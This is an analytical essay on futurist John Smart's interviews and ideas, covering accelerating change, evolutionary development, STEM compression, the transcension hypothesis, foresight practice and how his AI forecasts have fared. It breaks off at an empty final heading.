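# John Smart's interviews on accelerating change and AI

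## John Smart and the record of his interviews

John M. Smart is an American futurist who studies why some kinds of change speed up while others slow down. He founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a non-profit that has since become the Evo-Devo Institute. He also heads Foresight University, a training and consulting company, and wrote the textbook *Introduction to Foresight* (2021). Since 1999 he has argued that technology accelerates for natural reasons, and that machine intelligence is the next stage of a process much older than humans. He has explained this view in talks and long interviews for more than two decades.

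Before turning to futures work, Smart studied at Berkeley's business school and started three companies, as he recalled in *Future of Systems with John Smart Part 1*, an episode of Steve Fisher's podcast Think Forward. The third company, Hyperlearning, tutored science students and prepared them for tests, and he and his partner sold it to the Princeton Review. He then took a master's degree in futures studies at the University of Houston. He also studied physiology and medicine at the University of California, San Diego, where James Grier Miller, a pioneer of living systems theory, taught him systems thinking, according to the author biography in AbeBooks' *John Smart*. That training shows in his interviews, where he often explains companies, countries and the universe by comparing them to organisms.

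In 1999 Smart started SingularityWatch.com, which Edge's *John Smart* describes as the first website for a fully multidisciplinary study of accelerating change. The biography in Danaylov's *John Smart* (2022) dates the Acceleration Studies Foundation to 2003 and Foresight University to 2016. It dates Evo-Devo Universe, a community of complexity researchers that Smart co-founded, to 2008.

### The appearances and what survives of them

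- 20 May 2003. Smart spoke to about thirty people in a student residence at Stanford on the kinds of singularity, the history of acceleration, and evolution and development. A listener published his notes, Peter Y. Chou's *Understanding the Singularity* (2003). Chou combined what he heard with slide headings, passages from Smart's website and comments of his own in square brackets, so part of the wording is Smart's written prose.
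- May 2006. At the Metaverse Roadmap Summit, a meeting about virtual worlds, Smart answered questions on digital assistants, the web, spoken interfaces and public broadband. Elon University's *One of 24 Metaverse Summit question-answer sets* is an edited transcript with only the most "telling" answers. Recordings exist too.
- 2 May 2012. Nikola Danaylov interviewed him for an hour on the podcast Singularity 1 on 1, about foresight education, black holes, the physical limits of computing and STEM compression, Smart's idea that leading systems compute with ever less space, time, energy and matter. Danaylov's *John Smart* (2012) has audio, video and a list of topics.
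- January 2013. Adam Ford filmed an interview on digital twins, AI and STEM compression. A short notice survives beside the video, 33rd Square's *John Smart Talks Digital Twins, AI and STEM Compression* (2013), dated 22 January.
- March 2022. Danaylov's second interview, which he posted on the 23rd, ran for two hours and took in foresight, the timeline to general AI, existential threats and the transcension hypothesis. Again there are audio, video and a list of topics.
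- 24 June 2022. Brett King and Robert Tercek had Smart on episode 14 of their podcast The Futurists to discuss foresight, networks, basic income and personal AIs. A full machine transcript exists, The Futurists' *John Smart, CEO of Foresight University*. Its page bears a stamp of September 2023, but the June 2022 date comes from the archive of The Futurists itself, and talk in the episode of a stock market down by a quarter fits that summer.
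- September 2022. Smart appeared with the neuroscientist Danko Nikolic to discuss whether AI builders should copy brains alone or also the way genes build organisms. Danaylov's *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis* (2022), posted on the 1st, has audio, video and a list of topics.
- 24 June 2024. Peter Hayward talked with him about *Introduction to Foresight* on the podcast FuturePod. A two-line description accompanies the audio of Hayward's *Why Foresight Matters!* (2024).
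- Autumn 2024. Fisher split one conversation on systems, foresight and strategy into episodes 113 and 114 of Think Forward. The second half, Think Forward's *Future of Systems with John Smart Part 2* (2024), came out on 31 October. The transcript of episode 113 already contains the topics that Fisher lists for 114, so it probably covers both.
- 30 January 2026. Daniel Faggella questioned him for three hours and 47 minutes on The Trajectory, a podcast about what should succeed humanity. The date and length come from a directory entry for The Trajectory's *John Smart* (2026). With the audio and video, Faggella's *John Smart* offers a summary: the subjects were the stages through which intelligence develops and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one more of them.

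Smart's own words come from four texts, dated 2003, 2006, 2022 and 2024. Only the last two are full transcripts. Both contain transcription software errors ("hip campus" for the hippocampus, "devil" for "devo"), and the transcript of The Futurists does not show who is speaking. For the years between 2006 and 2022, the written record gives little more than the subjects of his interviews, so it is limited evidence of when he changed his mind.

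### Accelerating change and the singularity

Smart uses "accelerating change" to describe his observation that some processes, computing above all, go faster every year while others slow down. He gave Fisher an example of each. Moore's law, in Smart's version, is that computers become twice as powerful per dollar every two to three years. For Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), he said that the number of new drugs the US regulator approved per billion dollars spent had halved about every nine years since 1950.

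Smart attributes the slow half to richer societies valuing human life more and so demanding more oversight of anything large or risky, such as a drug, a bridge or an aircraft carrier. The fast half consists of digital information and engineering at very small scales, where developers can shrink the product and face few regulators. He finds the same split within biotechnology, where work on crops and yeast advances faster than work on animals. If oversight slows progress, though, some of the acceleration depends on a political choice, and governments could scrutinize computing as they do medicines.

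Smart gave a more physical account in 2003. According to Chou's notes, he said growth in living systems levels off because resources run short within a niche and competitors of similar complexity crowd into it. He argued that computing avoids both limits because each calculation needs fewer resources than the last and nothing else competes for the niche. He called computation the only thing in the universe that does not slow down.

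Smart expects growth in the human-scale world to level off and then often reverse. He spoke to Fisher of an "age of peaks" in cars, oil, plastic and population. Some of these peaks may well come, but he was wrong to say that steel had already peaked in 2010, because world steel output has grown since.

The technological singularity is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and drives further change itself. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and a point past which people must discard their old models. Smart's foundation adopted the term and used it more broadly. *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004), a page for the foundation's Accelerating Change conference, describes a singularity as a kind of phase change, after which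 new laws hold that nobody can fully understand beforehand. It counts the emergence of human consciousness as an earlier singularity.

At Stanford, Smart distinguished six kinds of singularity. Three come from mathematics and physics: points where equations run to infinity, abrupt changes of physical state, and black holes. The computational kind treats the universe as a computing system, the "developmental" kind holds that accelerating change converges on an end, and the technological kind is the arrival of effective machine consciousness. Smart differs from Vinge over the developmental kind. For Vinge, the singularity matters because it prevents us from foreseeing what comes after. Smart agrees that much beyond it is unknowable, but he thinks we can foresee its arrival as a stage, much as a parent can foresee puberty without knowing what the teenager will be like.

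### Evolution and development

That confidence rests on a distinction from biology between evolution and development, which Smart likes to demonstrate with his hands. He held up his left hand for Fisher with the fingers spread to represent evolution, Darwin's tree of life, which branches unpredictably into ever more species. He used his right hand to show development, in which many paths converge on one end. An embryo, for example, begins as a chaotic mix of molecules and dividing cells but very reliably reaches the adult form of its species.

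The two kinds of change work on the same body at once. Smart's key example in 2003 was "the twin's thumbprints". Chou wrote down only the name, but the biology is familiar. Identical twins have the same genes and predictably grow thumbs in the same place on the same schedule, but the ridges on those thumbs differ in ways nobody can predict.

On The Futurists, Smart explained the distinction in terms of genes. He said one set creates variety, while another, about 5% of the total, herds the molecular chaos towards a predictable order. He called the second set "cat herder genes". The image is helpful but oversimplifies the biology. Many of the genes that steer development are very old and change little, yet changes in when and where they switch on are also a main source of new body forms. Biologists in the field of evo-devo study that interplay and do not sort genes into these two groups.

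Smart extends this argument to the future in general. Living things combine open-ended exploration with reliable unfolding. He reasons that societies, technologies and perhaps the universe should do the same, because they are also complex adaptive systems, and that whatever unfolds reliably can be predicted. Chou quotes him in 2003 as saying that "all the future is not predictable" but that "special subsets" are extremely so. The examples he gave Fisher included Peter Turchin's work on cycles of social unrest and Carlota Perez's on the recurring course of technological revolutions. Smart called large, regular cycles like these a developmental signature.

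Smart's argument is weakest where it extends from organisms to everything else. An embryologist can say what a chick embryo will become because people have watched many chicks hatch, and because selection over many generations has shaped the genes that guide its growth. Human history has happened only once, and nobody has found anything that guides it as genes guide an embryo. Smart has an answer, but it requires a large assumption. In the Stanford talk he took up the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes give birth to new universes, and asked whether universes might reproduce as organisms do through seeds. If they do, ours has ancestors, and selection among them could have favoured laws of nature that reliably lead to intelligence. The summary of his 2015 paper on "evolutionary developmentalism" in Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* likewise applies the idea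 to adaptive systems "capable of replication". But no one has observed a parent or sibling of our universe, so nobody can check the part of the theory that would make cosmic history resemble an embryo's growth.

His more accessible evidence, which the same summary cites, is convergent evolution. Separate lineages often arrive at the same design; octopuses and vertebrates, for instance, evolved camera-like eyes independently. These repeated trials are good evidence that some outcomes are much more likely than others. Human history offers a few similar trials. People in several parts of the world independently took up farming and invented writing, which suggests that those steps were no accident. But there has been only one trial for machine intelligence, in one connected world.

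Without repetition, it is easy to call a trend "developmental" after it has happened, but the label adds no information about the trend. Smart is sometimes open to this criticism. He told Fisher that anyone who speaks of economic, social or psychological development is "using the D word" and is therefore talking about the predictable features of those things. This argument relies only on the word's usage. Economists called growth "development" without having shown that it follows a fixed course, and Smart himself softened "predictable" to "probabilistic" in the same remark.

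The timetable in his 2003 slides has a similar problem. It divides Western history since 1390 into periods, each ten years shorter than the one before, from 110 years ending in 1500 to a 40-year first computer revolution ending in 1990. If the series continues, it runs out in 2050. Smart added one more decade and placed the singularity at about 2060. No historian would find such regular boundaries without looking for them, and a different choice of turning points would give a different date. Smart fairly called the final stretch of the scheme a "caricature", but his date depends on that stretch.

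His favourite maxim, that networks always win, has the same looseness. On The Futurists he supported it with the fall of Rome and the meteorite that killed the dinosaurs. The Western Empire and the dinosaurs both lost, and the maxim holds only because whatever survived them counts as the network. Smart did make one related claim that biologists could test, that genetic complexity did not fall in any of the great extinctions, and the idea would be stronger if he relied on that.

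Smart has seen this difficulty, and one of his closing questions in the Stanford talk was what methods one would use "to distinguish evolutionary randomness from developmental trajectory". Danaylov also quotes a passage in which Smart warns against "both overly free and overly determined models of the future". Chou's notes do contain a simple method, which is to check whether a trend that looks predictable holds for two or three years, then for five to ten.

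One of Smart's slides shows a trend that passed a harder version of that test. In 1977 the chemist Richard Dickerson fitted a formula to the number of protein structures that scientists had solved, which had risen from one in 1961 to 23. The formula predicted 12,066 structures by late March 2001, and the actual count was 12,123, an error of less than half a percent. Dickerson published the curve first, so relabelling cannot explain the match. His success shows that some technical trends are steady enough to forecast from the data alone. It lends less support to the theory of development, because the formula didn't depend on any theory of embryos or universes, and because presenters tend not to show equally smooth curves whose forecasts failed.

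## STEM compression and the transcension hypothesis

Smart expects STEM compression, the trend towards doing each computation with less space, time, energy and matter, to last as long as intelligence does. His best-known proposal, the transcension hypothesis, holds that advanced civilisations follow this trend, using ever smaller and denser machines, until they leave the visible universe. He first presented it to an academic audience at a Royal Society conference in 2010, according to his essay *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021).

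### Doing more with less

Shrinking a switch on a chip saves all four resources. The switch takes up less space and less silicon, it needs less energy because there is less charge to move, and its signal reaches the next switch sooner. Engineers can then fit more switches on the chip and use the faster computer to design its successor. Smart was already stressing this use of computers to design better ones in 2003. Chou's notes mention circuits that software had laid out without human designers, and programs that found solutions by trying millions of variants.

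Smart thinks the pattern is far older than chips. He showed his Stanford audience a list of eight "substrates" that process information, from galaxies and stars through cells, nervous systems and human culture to computers and a future conscious AI. His numbers came from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who calculates how much energy flows through each gram of a system every second. The first column shows the figures from Smart's slide, and the second gives the same values in watts per kilogram.

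| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Stars | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Early planets | 75 | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 900 | 0.09 |
| Animals | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brains | 150,000 | 15 |
| Human culture | 500,000 | 50 |
| Internal combustion engines | 10⁶ | 100 |
| Jets | 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| Pentium chips | 10¹¹ | 10 million |

The figure for stars is low even though the sun is so powerful. The sun's power comes from its size, and a kilogram of it gives off much less energy than a kilogram of houseplant uses in the same time.

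At first sight the table contradicts STEM compression, since the energy figures go up and compression means using less. The two fit together because energy flow per gram is a product:

energy flow per gram = computations per gram each second × energy per computation

If engineers get a thousand times more computations per second out of each gram and cut the energy each computation uses a hundredfold, energy flow per gram still rises tenfold.

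Chaisson's measure also rises when a machine wastes energy, so a badly designed chip that did the same work but ran hotter would score higher. A jet engine scores more than 600 times higher than a brain, though it is not more intelligent. The series is decent evidence that many newer structures move more energy through less matter, but it does not measure intelligence.

The figure for chips also depends heavily on what one weighs. A Pentium drew a few tens of watts at most, so it reaches ten million watts per kilogram only if one counts a few thousandths of a gram of silicon and leaves out the rest of the chip, its casing and its fan. A two-kilogram laptop that draws 30 watts uses 15 watts per kilogram, the same as the brain.

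### Inner space and outer space

By 2024 Smart was calling the fast side of change "inner space", the realm of simulation and very small machines, and the slow side "outer space", the world of large physical things. He told Fisher that Moore's law belongs to inner space and that Eroom's law, the decline in new drugs per dollar, belongs to outer space.

Eroom's law fits this division badly. A drug molecule is about as small as anything people manufacture, and chemists make and screen molecules far faster than they did in 1950. The expensive part is showing that a molecule is safe and effective in people, and Smart himself blames the slowdown on oversight. His contrast therefore has more to do with testing than with size, because engineers can test a circuit cheaply in software, while doctors must test a drug on people.

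Smart says the move into inner space has two parts, densification and dematerialisation. Densification means bringing things closer together and making them smaller. Besides chips, he gave Fisher cities and corporate supply chains as examples of dense arrangements that work better than sparse ones. Dematerialisation means replacing a physical process with information, either by digitising it (recording measurements that can partly stand in for it) or by simulating it (building a model in which to try out choices before acting). Smart regards the human brain as the most densified and dematerialised object known, because it can test a plan in thought instead of in what he called "slow, expensive, risky, simple outer space".

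Fisher raised an obvious difficulty for the "age of peaks" by asking whether a boom in rocket building would delay the peak in steel. Smart replied that the next explosion of growth will come in digital minds, robots and sensors. He said each generation of these uses fewer resources than the last, whereas human children use at least as many as their parents.

### The road to black holes

Smart set out the full argument in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), a paper in the journal *Acta Astronautica*. It has four steps.

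1. Computing rewards density, so an advancing civilisation gains more from packing its machines closer together than from occupying more space.
2. Density has a limit. Any mass becomes a black hole if something squeezes it small enough; for the Earth, that means a ball with a radius of about nine millimetres. A civilisation that keeps compressing will therefore end up in something like a black hole.
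3. The path is developmental in Smart's sense, so nearly every civilisation takes it.
4. Astronomers therefore see an empty sky, because mature civilisations have already gone.

The last step is an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of aliens in a galaxy old enough for them to have crossed it many times. Others had suggested before Smart that aliens had turned into something else. In his survey *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), the astronomer Milan Ćirković traces this type of answer to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and treats an earlier version of Smart's idea as a variation on it. Smart adds a direction and a mechanism, proposing that civilizations move inward through STEM compression.

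Danaylov lists two ways of ranking civilisations among the subjects of his 2012 interview with Smart, and both help clarify the choice of direction. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they can use: a planet's worth for Type I, a star's for Type II and a galaxy's for Type III. The cosmologist John Barrow ranked them by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects of their own size down through genes, molecules, atoms and nuclei to elementary particles and finally space and time.

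Smart's colleague Clément Vidal, a philosopher, prefers Barrow's scale. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, has published his argument that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones, and that at small scales the speed of light is not a hindrance. He has a point if scales are counted in powers of ten, since the observable universe is about 27 powers of ten larger than a metre, while the Planck length, where current physics stops working, is 35 smaller. But the smallest things anyone knows how to build with are atomic nuclei, 15 powers of ten below a metre, and nobody has found parts for a machine in the 20 below that.

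### Whether density replaces expansion

Smart treats inward and outward growth as alternatives, but a civilisation can advance on both scales at once, as humans have so far. World energy use has roughly quadrupled since 1965, when Gordon Moore first described the trend in chips. As efficiency lowers the cost of each computation, people run many more of them. Smart's example of cities also shows both kinds of growth, because a city concentrates people while drawing food, water and metal from an area many times its own size.

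The companies that buy the densest computers on Earth now plan to expand outward, sending computers into orbit to collect more sunlight. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes a data-centre satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, with solar panels about 70 metres across and an average computing load of 120 kilowatts. The company wants up to a million of them, which would put 120 gigawatts of computing in orbit. Ivliev rightly calls such targets ambitions, not engineering results.

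Smart gave his fullest reply on material use in 2021, to a reader who feared that climate change could bring down civilisation. He wrote that "everyone with electronics is choosing increasingly dematerialized lifestyles" and recommended Andrew McAfee's book *More from Less* (2019). McAfee shows that the United States has used less of many materials while its economy grew. But global extraction has kept rising, and Smart weakened his case by adding that population was "collapsing globally" when it was still growing.

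### Computing at the limit

Even if density did replace expansion, a black hole might be a poor place to compute. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That limit depends on the matter's energy, so compressing the matter doesn't raise it. Compression does let signals cross the machine sooner, which helps with tasks where each step must wait for the one before, but it also reduces memory. By Lloyd's figures, the kilogram could store about 10³¹ bits in a volume of one litre but only about 10¹⁶ as a black hole. Physicists also don't agree on how, or in what form, information gets out of a black hole, so nobody knows how a user would read the answer.

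Smart hedges by writing of "black-hole-like" places, and he thinks they offer more than raw computing. One attraction is that clocks run more slowly deep in a strong gravitational field than far away, so a civilisation there would have a shorter wait, by its own clocks, to see the distant future. But the same effect counts against black holes as computers, because a machine in that field gets less done for every year that passes outside.

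The other attraction is contact with other civilisations. In his 2021 essay, Smart reports speculation by "a few astrophysicists" that such places might connect a civilisation "instantly" with every other that had entered one. The civilisations would then compare what they had learned and perhaps make a new universe. Known physics allows a slower and smaller version, in which gravity brings black holes together and they merge, but only within a group of galaxies. The accelerating expansion of space permanently separates more distant groups, so a meeting of all civilisations would need a shortcut that no one has shown to exist.

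### One exception is enough

The hypothesis is most vulnerable in its claim that nearly every civilisation takes the same path. A single civilisation that preferred to spread could fill a galaxy, and Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how little energy it would need to reach other galaxies too. In their design, machines take apart the planet Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun, which then powers the launch of self-copying probes, one or more for every galaxy within reach. With a 30-gram copying machine on a fusion rocket travelling at 80% of the speed of light, the whole launch takes six hours of the sun's output. With a 500-tonne copier, a deliberately pessimistic choice, it takes about 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

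Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. They listed several motives for sending them. Some groups would want to spread what they value, and others would want to escape their rulers, who might launch their own probes to stop them. A cautious civilisation might spread as insurance against disaster, or to stop a rival from getting there first. Any theory that all civilisations come to behave alike must explain why none of these motives prevails in any group. Armstrong and Sandberg cite Smart's paper as their example of such a theory and say it is "perhaps stretching credulity".

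Smart's reply in the 2012 paper draws on embryology. He argues that civilisations that stay in ordinary space would be developmental failures, which are very rare late in an organism's life. He made a similar point in 2021, saying that an embryo's survival is uncertain but a mature organism has networks that keep it stable.

The heart reliably develops on the left in human embryos, yet in roughly one person in 10,000 the internal organs grow in mirror image. If each of those 2.6 million galaxies had produced just one civilisation in time, and one in 10,000 of these civilisations likewise chose to expand, about 260 would have sent probes that could be here by now. An empty sky would be likely only if the share that expanded were well below one in 2.6 million. Smart needs it to be lower still, because he believes that Earth-like planets are common and that machine life is inevitable on all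 of them. He concedes that there is "little science today to prove or disprove" that belief.

The appeal to maturity doesn't rescue the argument either. Smart allows that young civilisations may do some engineering in small parts of a few galaxies before they turn inward. But a self-copying probe keeps copying itself whatever happens to its makers, so one launch by a young civilisation would be enough to spread probes beyond those regions.

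Smart also suggests that every advanced civilisation would come to think it wrong to send one-way messages or probes, because these would make the civilisations that received them more alike and leave them with less to offer one another when they finally met. His own essay commemorates a counterexample, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who began broadcasting greetings to nearby stars in 1999 and, as Smart says, did not ask permission. Earth is hardly an advanced civilisation by Smart's standards, but Zaitsev needed only access to a radio telescope and a conviction that he was doing good to send them.

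The figures for travel between galaxies rest on some fragile assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg say that if space contained ten times as many large dust particles as they assumed, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, avoids this problem by limiting his version of the objection to the Milky Way. He considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light, which needs about as much energy as falls on a square kilometre of solar panels in nine hours. It could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. He replies to Smart that a civilisation could do all its serious computing in a small, dense space and still send out, as a backup, a few probes that need little energy.

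Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation with self-sustaining industry in space has arisen close enough to reach us. This is too confident, because the probes he describes would be quiet and nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly enough to rule out a ten-kilogram object. The objection to Smart still holds, because turning inward is no reason for a civilisation to give up a backup that takes almost no resources.

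*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains the empty sky without assuming that advanced civilisations choose not to expand. In its model, "loud" civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, visibly change the space they occupy, and already hold 40 to 50% of the universe. We see none because light from such a civilisation would arrive only shortly before the civilisation itself, and anyone it had already overtaken would no longer be there to see it. The model also explains why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe, which the transcension hypothesis does not address. But humans look early only if evolution had to pass several very unlikely steps, probably between three and twelve by the model's measure.

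Hanson and colleagues also worked out how often "quiet" civilisations, the kind Smart expects, could turn loud. If loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 ever turns loud. For one to be active there now, the figure is one in ten million. They call such odds bad news for humanity, because the odds suggest that something usually stops civilisations from spreading. Smart could accept the odds without seeing them as bad news, because he thinks civilisations stay quiet when they succeed. He would still have to explain how success could be so uniform.

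### What astronomers could look for

Smart says in his paper that astronomers could test the idea by looking for two signs. Every young civilisation's stray radio and television signals should stop once its machines overtake it. And as astronomers map living planets across the galaxy, they should find a ring nearer the centre where such planets are scarce, because civilisations there are older and have already left.

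Both signs could have causes other than transcension. A planet also stops emitting radio signals if its inhabitants die out or move their broadcasts to cable. Living planets might be scarce towards the centre of the galaxy because exploding stars are more common there and sterilise nearby planets. Astronomers already account for this when they estimate where life can survive.

Evidence against the transcension hypothesis would be easier to recognise than evidence for it. If astronomers found a galaxy that an old civilisation had entirely rebuilt, Smart would be wrong. A smaller find would be less conclusive, because he could attribute it to a civilisation that had not yet matured, and he has not said how large or old a civilisation must be to count as mature.

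## Foresight practice and Smart's own forecasts

Most of Smart's paid work concerns more immediate questions than whether old civilisations leave the visible universe, which nobody will settle soon. He teaches organisations, many of them in defence, to plan under uncertainty. Several of his own forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates.

### Futurists and foresighters

Smart told The Futurists that a futurist is anyone who talks to others about the future. He prefers to call himself a "foresighter", meaning someone with a client or a task who analyses the future in enough detail, or far enough ahead, for uncertainty to matter. A trader betting on prices ten minutes from now is doing foresight, and so is a climate scientist modelling the next few centuries, but an engineer who designs a building from known models is not.

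Smart defines strategic foresight as "anything you do prior to strategy". This is too loose to separate good foresight from bad, since an idle guess also comes before strategy. It is a good sales pitch, though, because most managers can think of something they already do that fits.

Smart is more cautious about using the methods on large systems. He said people can apply them to themselves, a team, an organisation, a society, the planet or the universe. He thinks the last three are so complex that practitioners are "trading stories" and exposing those stories to as much criticism as possible. He told Fisher that a good story is a "Weeble story", after an egg-shaped toy from the 1970s with a weight in its base. Critics push the story over, and it rights itself if the trends and data support it. His examples were self-driving cars and talking computers, which futurists described in the 1990s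 and engineers built about 20 years later. But people can always defend a story without a date by saying it hasn't happened yet, so the test only works if someone sets a deadline.

### The order of work

The method starts from Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which Smart credits with three ways of looking ahead. Possible futures could happen, probable futures are likely whether or not anyone wants them, and preferable futures are the ones people want. Smart links the possible to evolution and the probable to development. He also adopts a change he credits to the sociologist Art Shostak, who in 2000 split the preferable into futures to aim for (preferred) and futures to avoid (preventable). Smart's own 2003 list, as Chou recorded it, consisted of exploratory, predictive, consensus-driven and agenda-driven studies. The last two both concern what somebody wants, and none covers preventable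 futures.

Smart derives an order of work from these four futures. A team collects what it knows and what it doesn't know, then agrees on a vision, and only then looks for risks to that vision. The vision comes first because, he says, a team that starts with threats spends its time on unlikely events that have nothing to do with its goals. He says that in most organisations about half the people naturally start with threats and half with opportunities, while in defence those who start with threats outnumber the others by at least two to one. He wants the two groups to argue, and he wants leaders to make it safe for them to do so.

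All of this is one step in a longer loop of learning, foresight, action and review, which Smart calls the "do loop". He modelled the name on military strategist John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). His favourite example of the learning step is the investor Ray Dalio, who early in the Covid pandemic gave his staff a book on the flu of a century before and asked how far events would repeat themselves. Smart told Fisher that he is strong on learning and foresight but does not act or review as much as he should, "particularly review".

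Suppose a baker is thinking of renting a stall at a Saturday market.

1. **Learning.** She asks the last bread seller how trade went. He sold about 70 loaves on dry days and 40 on wet ones.
2. **Knowns and unknowns.** The stall costs £60 a day and she makes £2 on each loaf, so she must sell 30 to break even. She doesn't know how often it will rain.
3. **Vision.** She wants to sell 80 loaves a week, for a profit of £100.
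4. **Risks.** Rain could leave her with unsold bread, and she knows that she tends to start baking late. She makes a plan: if Thursday's forecast is for rain, she will bake 40 loaves. Her brother will ring her at four in the morning.
5. **Action.** She runs the stall for eight Saturdays without reopening the question.
6. **Review.** It rained on four of them, and she sold an average of 55 loaves, for a profit of £50.

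The previous seller's figures, for four dry days and four wet ones, also average 55. The baker had a good forecast after the first step but then planned around her hopes instead. If she had skipped the review, she might have blamed the weather and kept expecting 80.

### The evidence from mental contrasting

Smart's case for putting visions before risks rests on the work of Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University and the University of Hamburg. In her technique, mental contrasting, people imagine the best result of fulfilling a wish and then the main obstacle in their way. In many trials, they also make an if-then plan like the baker's.

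Smart told Fisher about Oettingen's randomised trials, in which some people thought positively, then negatively, and then made a plan. He said these people became roughly 30 to 120% more accurate at predicting what they would get done, and got 50 to 150% more done. They also kept going longer when they met an unexpected obstacle, he said, though he called that measurement "squishy". He said the method works over any time horizon.

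Oettingen's papers support the general idea. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) report that positive thinking about the future on its own saps energy and leads to worse results, and that also thinking about the obstacles overcomes this problem. But *Future thought and behaviour change* (Oettingen, 2012) distinguishes two things that Smart groups together as "positive thinking". An expectation is a judgement of how likely success is, usually based on past performance, and high expectations help people succeed. A fantasy is a pleasant image of success, formed regardless of how likely success is.

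According to Oettingen, mental contrasting makes people pursue a goal harder if they have good reason to expect success, and let go of it if they don't. A team that used it well might therefore put less effort into some projects. That is arguably more useful to a strategist than a promise of higher output, since organisations find it hard to drop a failing plan.

Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, pooled 24 field-trial comparisons between people who used mental contrasting with if-then plans and people who did not, with 15,907 participants in all. The average gain was 0.34 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, an average user of the method would do better than about 63% of non-users, compared with 50% if the method had no effect. The estimate fell to 0.24 when Wang and colleagues corrected for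 small trials with disappointing results that may have gone unpublished.

The effects were much smaller in the two largest trials, which tested an eight-minute online exercise on 13,909 people taking internet courses. The effects on completion rates were 0.09 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, though the exercise helped students in individualist cultures but not those in collectivist ones. Two trials by Oettingen and her colleagues, with 56 and 40 students, gave effects of 0.60 and 0.97. Those students met an experimenter in person and reported their own results. Wang and colleagues found that the method works better when people meet an experimenter, but small trials that rely on self-report are also the most likely to produce inflated effects.

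Smart's percentages are hard to compare with these figures, because the percentage that corresponds to a given effect depends on how much people vary. The lower end of his range for output is possible. In one of the pooled trials, Angela Duckworth and her colleagues had 66 school students prepare for an exam, and those who used the method completed over 60% more practice questions, an effect of 0.52. But the average effect of 0.34 would mean 150% more output only if the standard deviation were more than four times the average output, which would be very unusual. Smart seems to have mistaken the best results for typical ones.

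His figure for predictive accuracy has less evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues pooled results on whether people reached their goals, not on how well they had predicted the outcome. Mental contrasting could plausibly improve predictions by making people less optimistic or by helping them achieve what they had optimistically predicted. Neither effect would make anyone better at forecasting technology, whose progress doesn't depend on the forecaster's effort.

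### Talking machines

Smart's most precise forecast dates from May 2006. In Elon University's transcript, he says that people will be able to talk to their computers and hear them answer in a natural conversational tone "sometime between 2012 and 2019". His modest standard was a "pidgin language" for dealing with machines that nobody would think of as intelligent, and his ambitious one was that by 2015 children would learn anything they liked by talking to the web through a phone.

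He was right by the modest standard. Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in late 2011, and Amazon began selling the Echo speaker in 2014. *Conversational Voice Assistants and a Case Study of Long Term Users* notes that many people have since brought such devices into their homes. But people used the devices mostly to give commands and ask simple questions. Free conversation on almost any subject came with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and gave a voice in September 2023. By the ambitious standard, Smart's dates were too early, by about four years for the end of his window and eight for the children, though the forecast was still a good one to have made before the iPhone existed.

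Smart's 2003 forecast was more accurate than his 2006 one. His Stanford timetable put language interfaces and software agents between 2020 and 2040, and both became common early in that period. In 2006 he predicted conversational interfaces up to a decade sooner. That forecast is a fair example of an error Smart likes to warn about, when people "mistake a clear view for a short distance".

In 2006 he also expected that some time after 2016 an avatar would whisper forgotten words in his ear during his "senior moments". He gave no end date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong. By his own account it had not come true by 2024, when he told Fisher that a digital version of a person was "gonna start completing your sentences when you have a senior moment". Software can already transcribe speech and guess a missing word, so getting people to accept a device that records every conversation is probably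 a bigger obstacle than making the software intelligent enough.

Smart grew more cautious later. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, the hosts of The Futurists talked about robots taking over most production. Smart replied that making machines safe around people, and giving them logic and common sense, "could take a lot longer". He gave no date, so nobody can score the remark strictly, but he was too pessimistic about logic. He may still be right about robots, which need to be far more reliable around people than a chatbot does.

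Smart was bolder in a May 2025 essay for Elon University, where he wrote of "how incremental the AI improvements will be over the next 10 years" and argued that truly self-improving AI must wait for discoveries in neuroscience and genetics. Results from the first 18 months count against his forecast. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 that was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

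Smart could answer that METR's tasks are largely software, and that progress on them is weak evidence about the rest of intelligence. But AI developers write software, so one would also expect self-improvement to begin there, with or without new neuroscience. Smart took a different tone in his next essay for the university, in March 2026, which he opened by reassuring readers who felt "overwhelmed by the speed of change".

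### The date of the singularity

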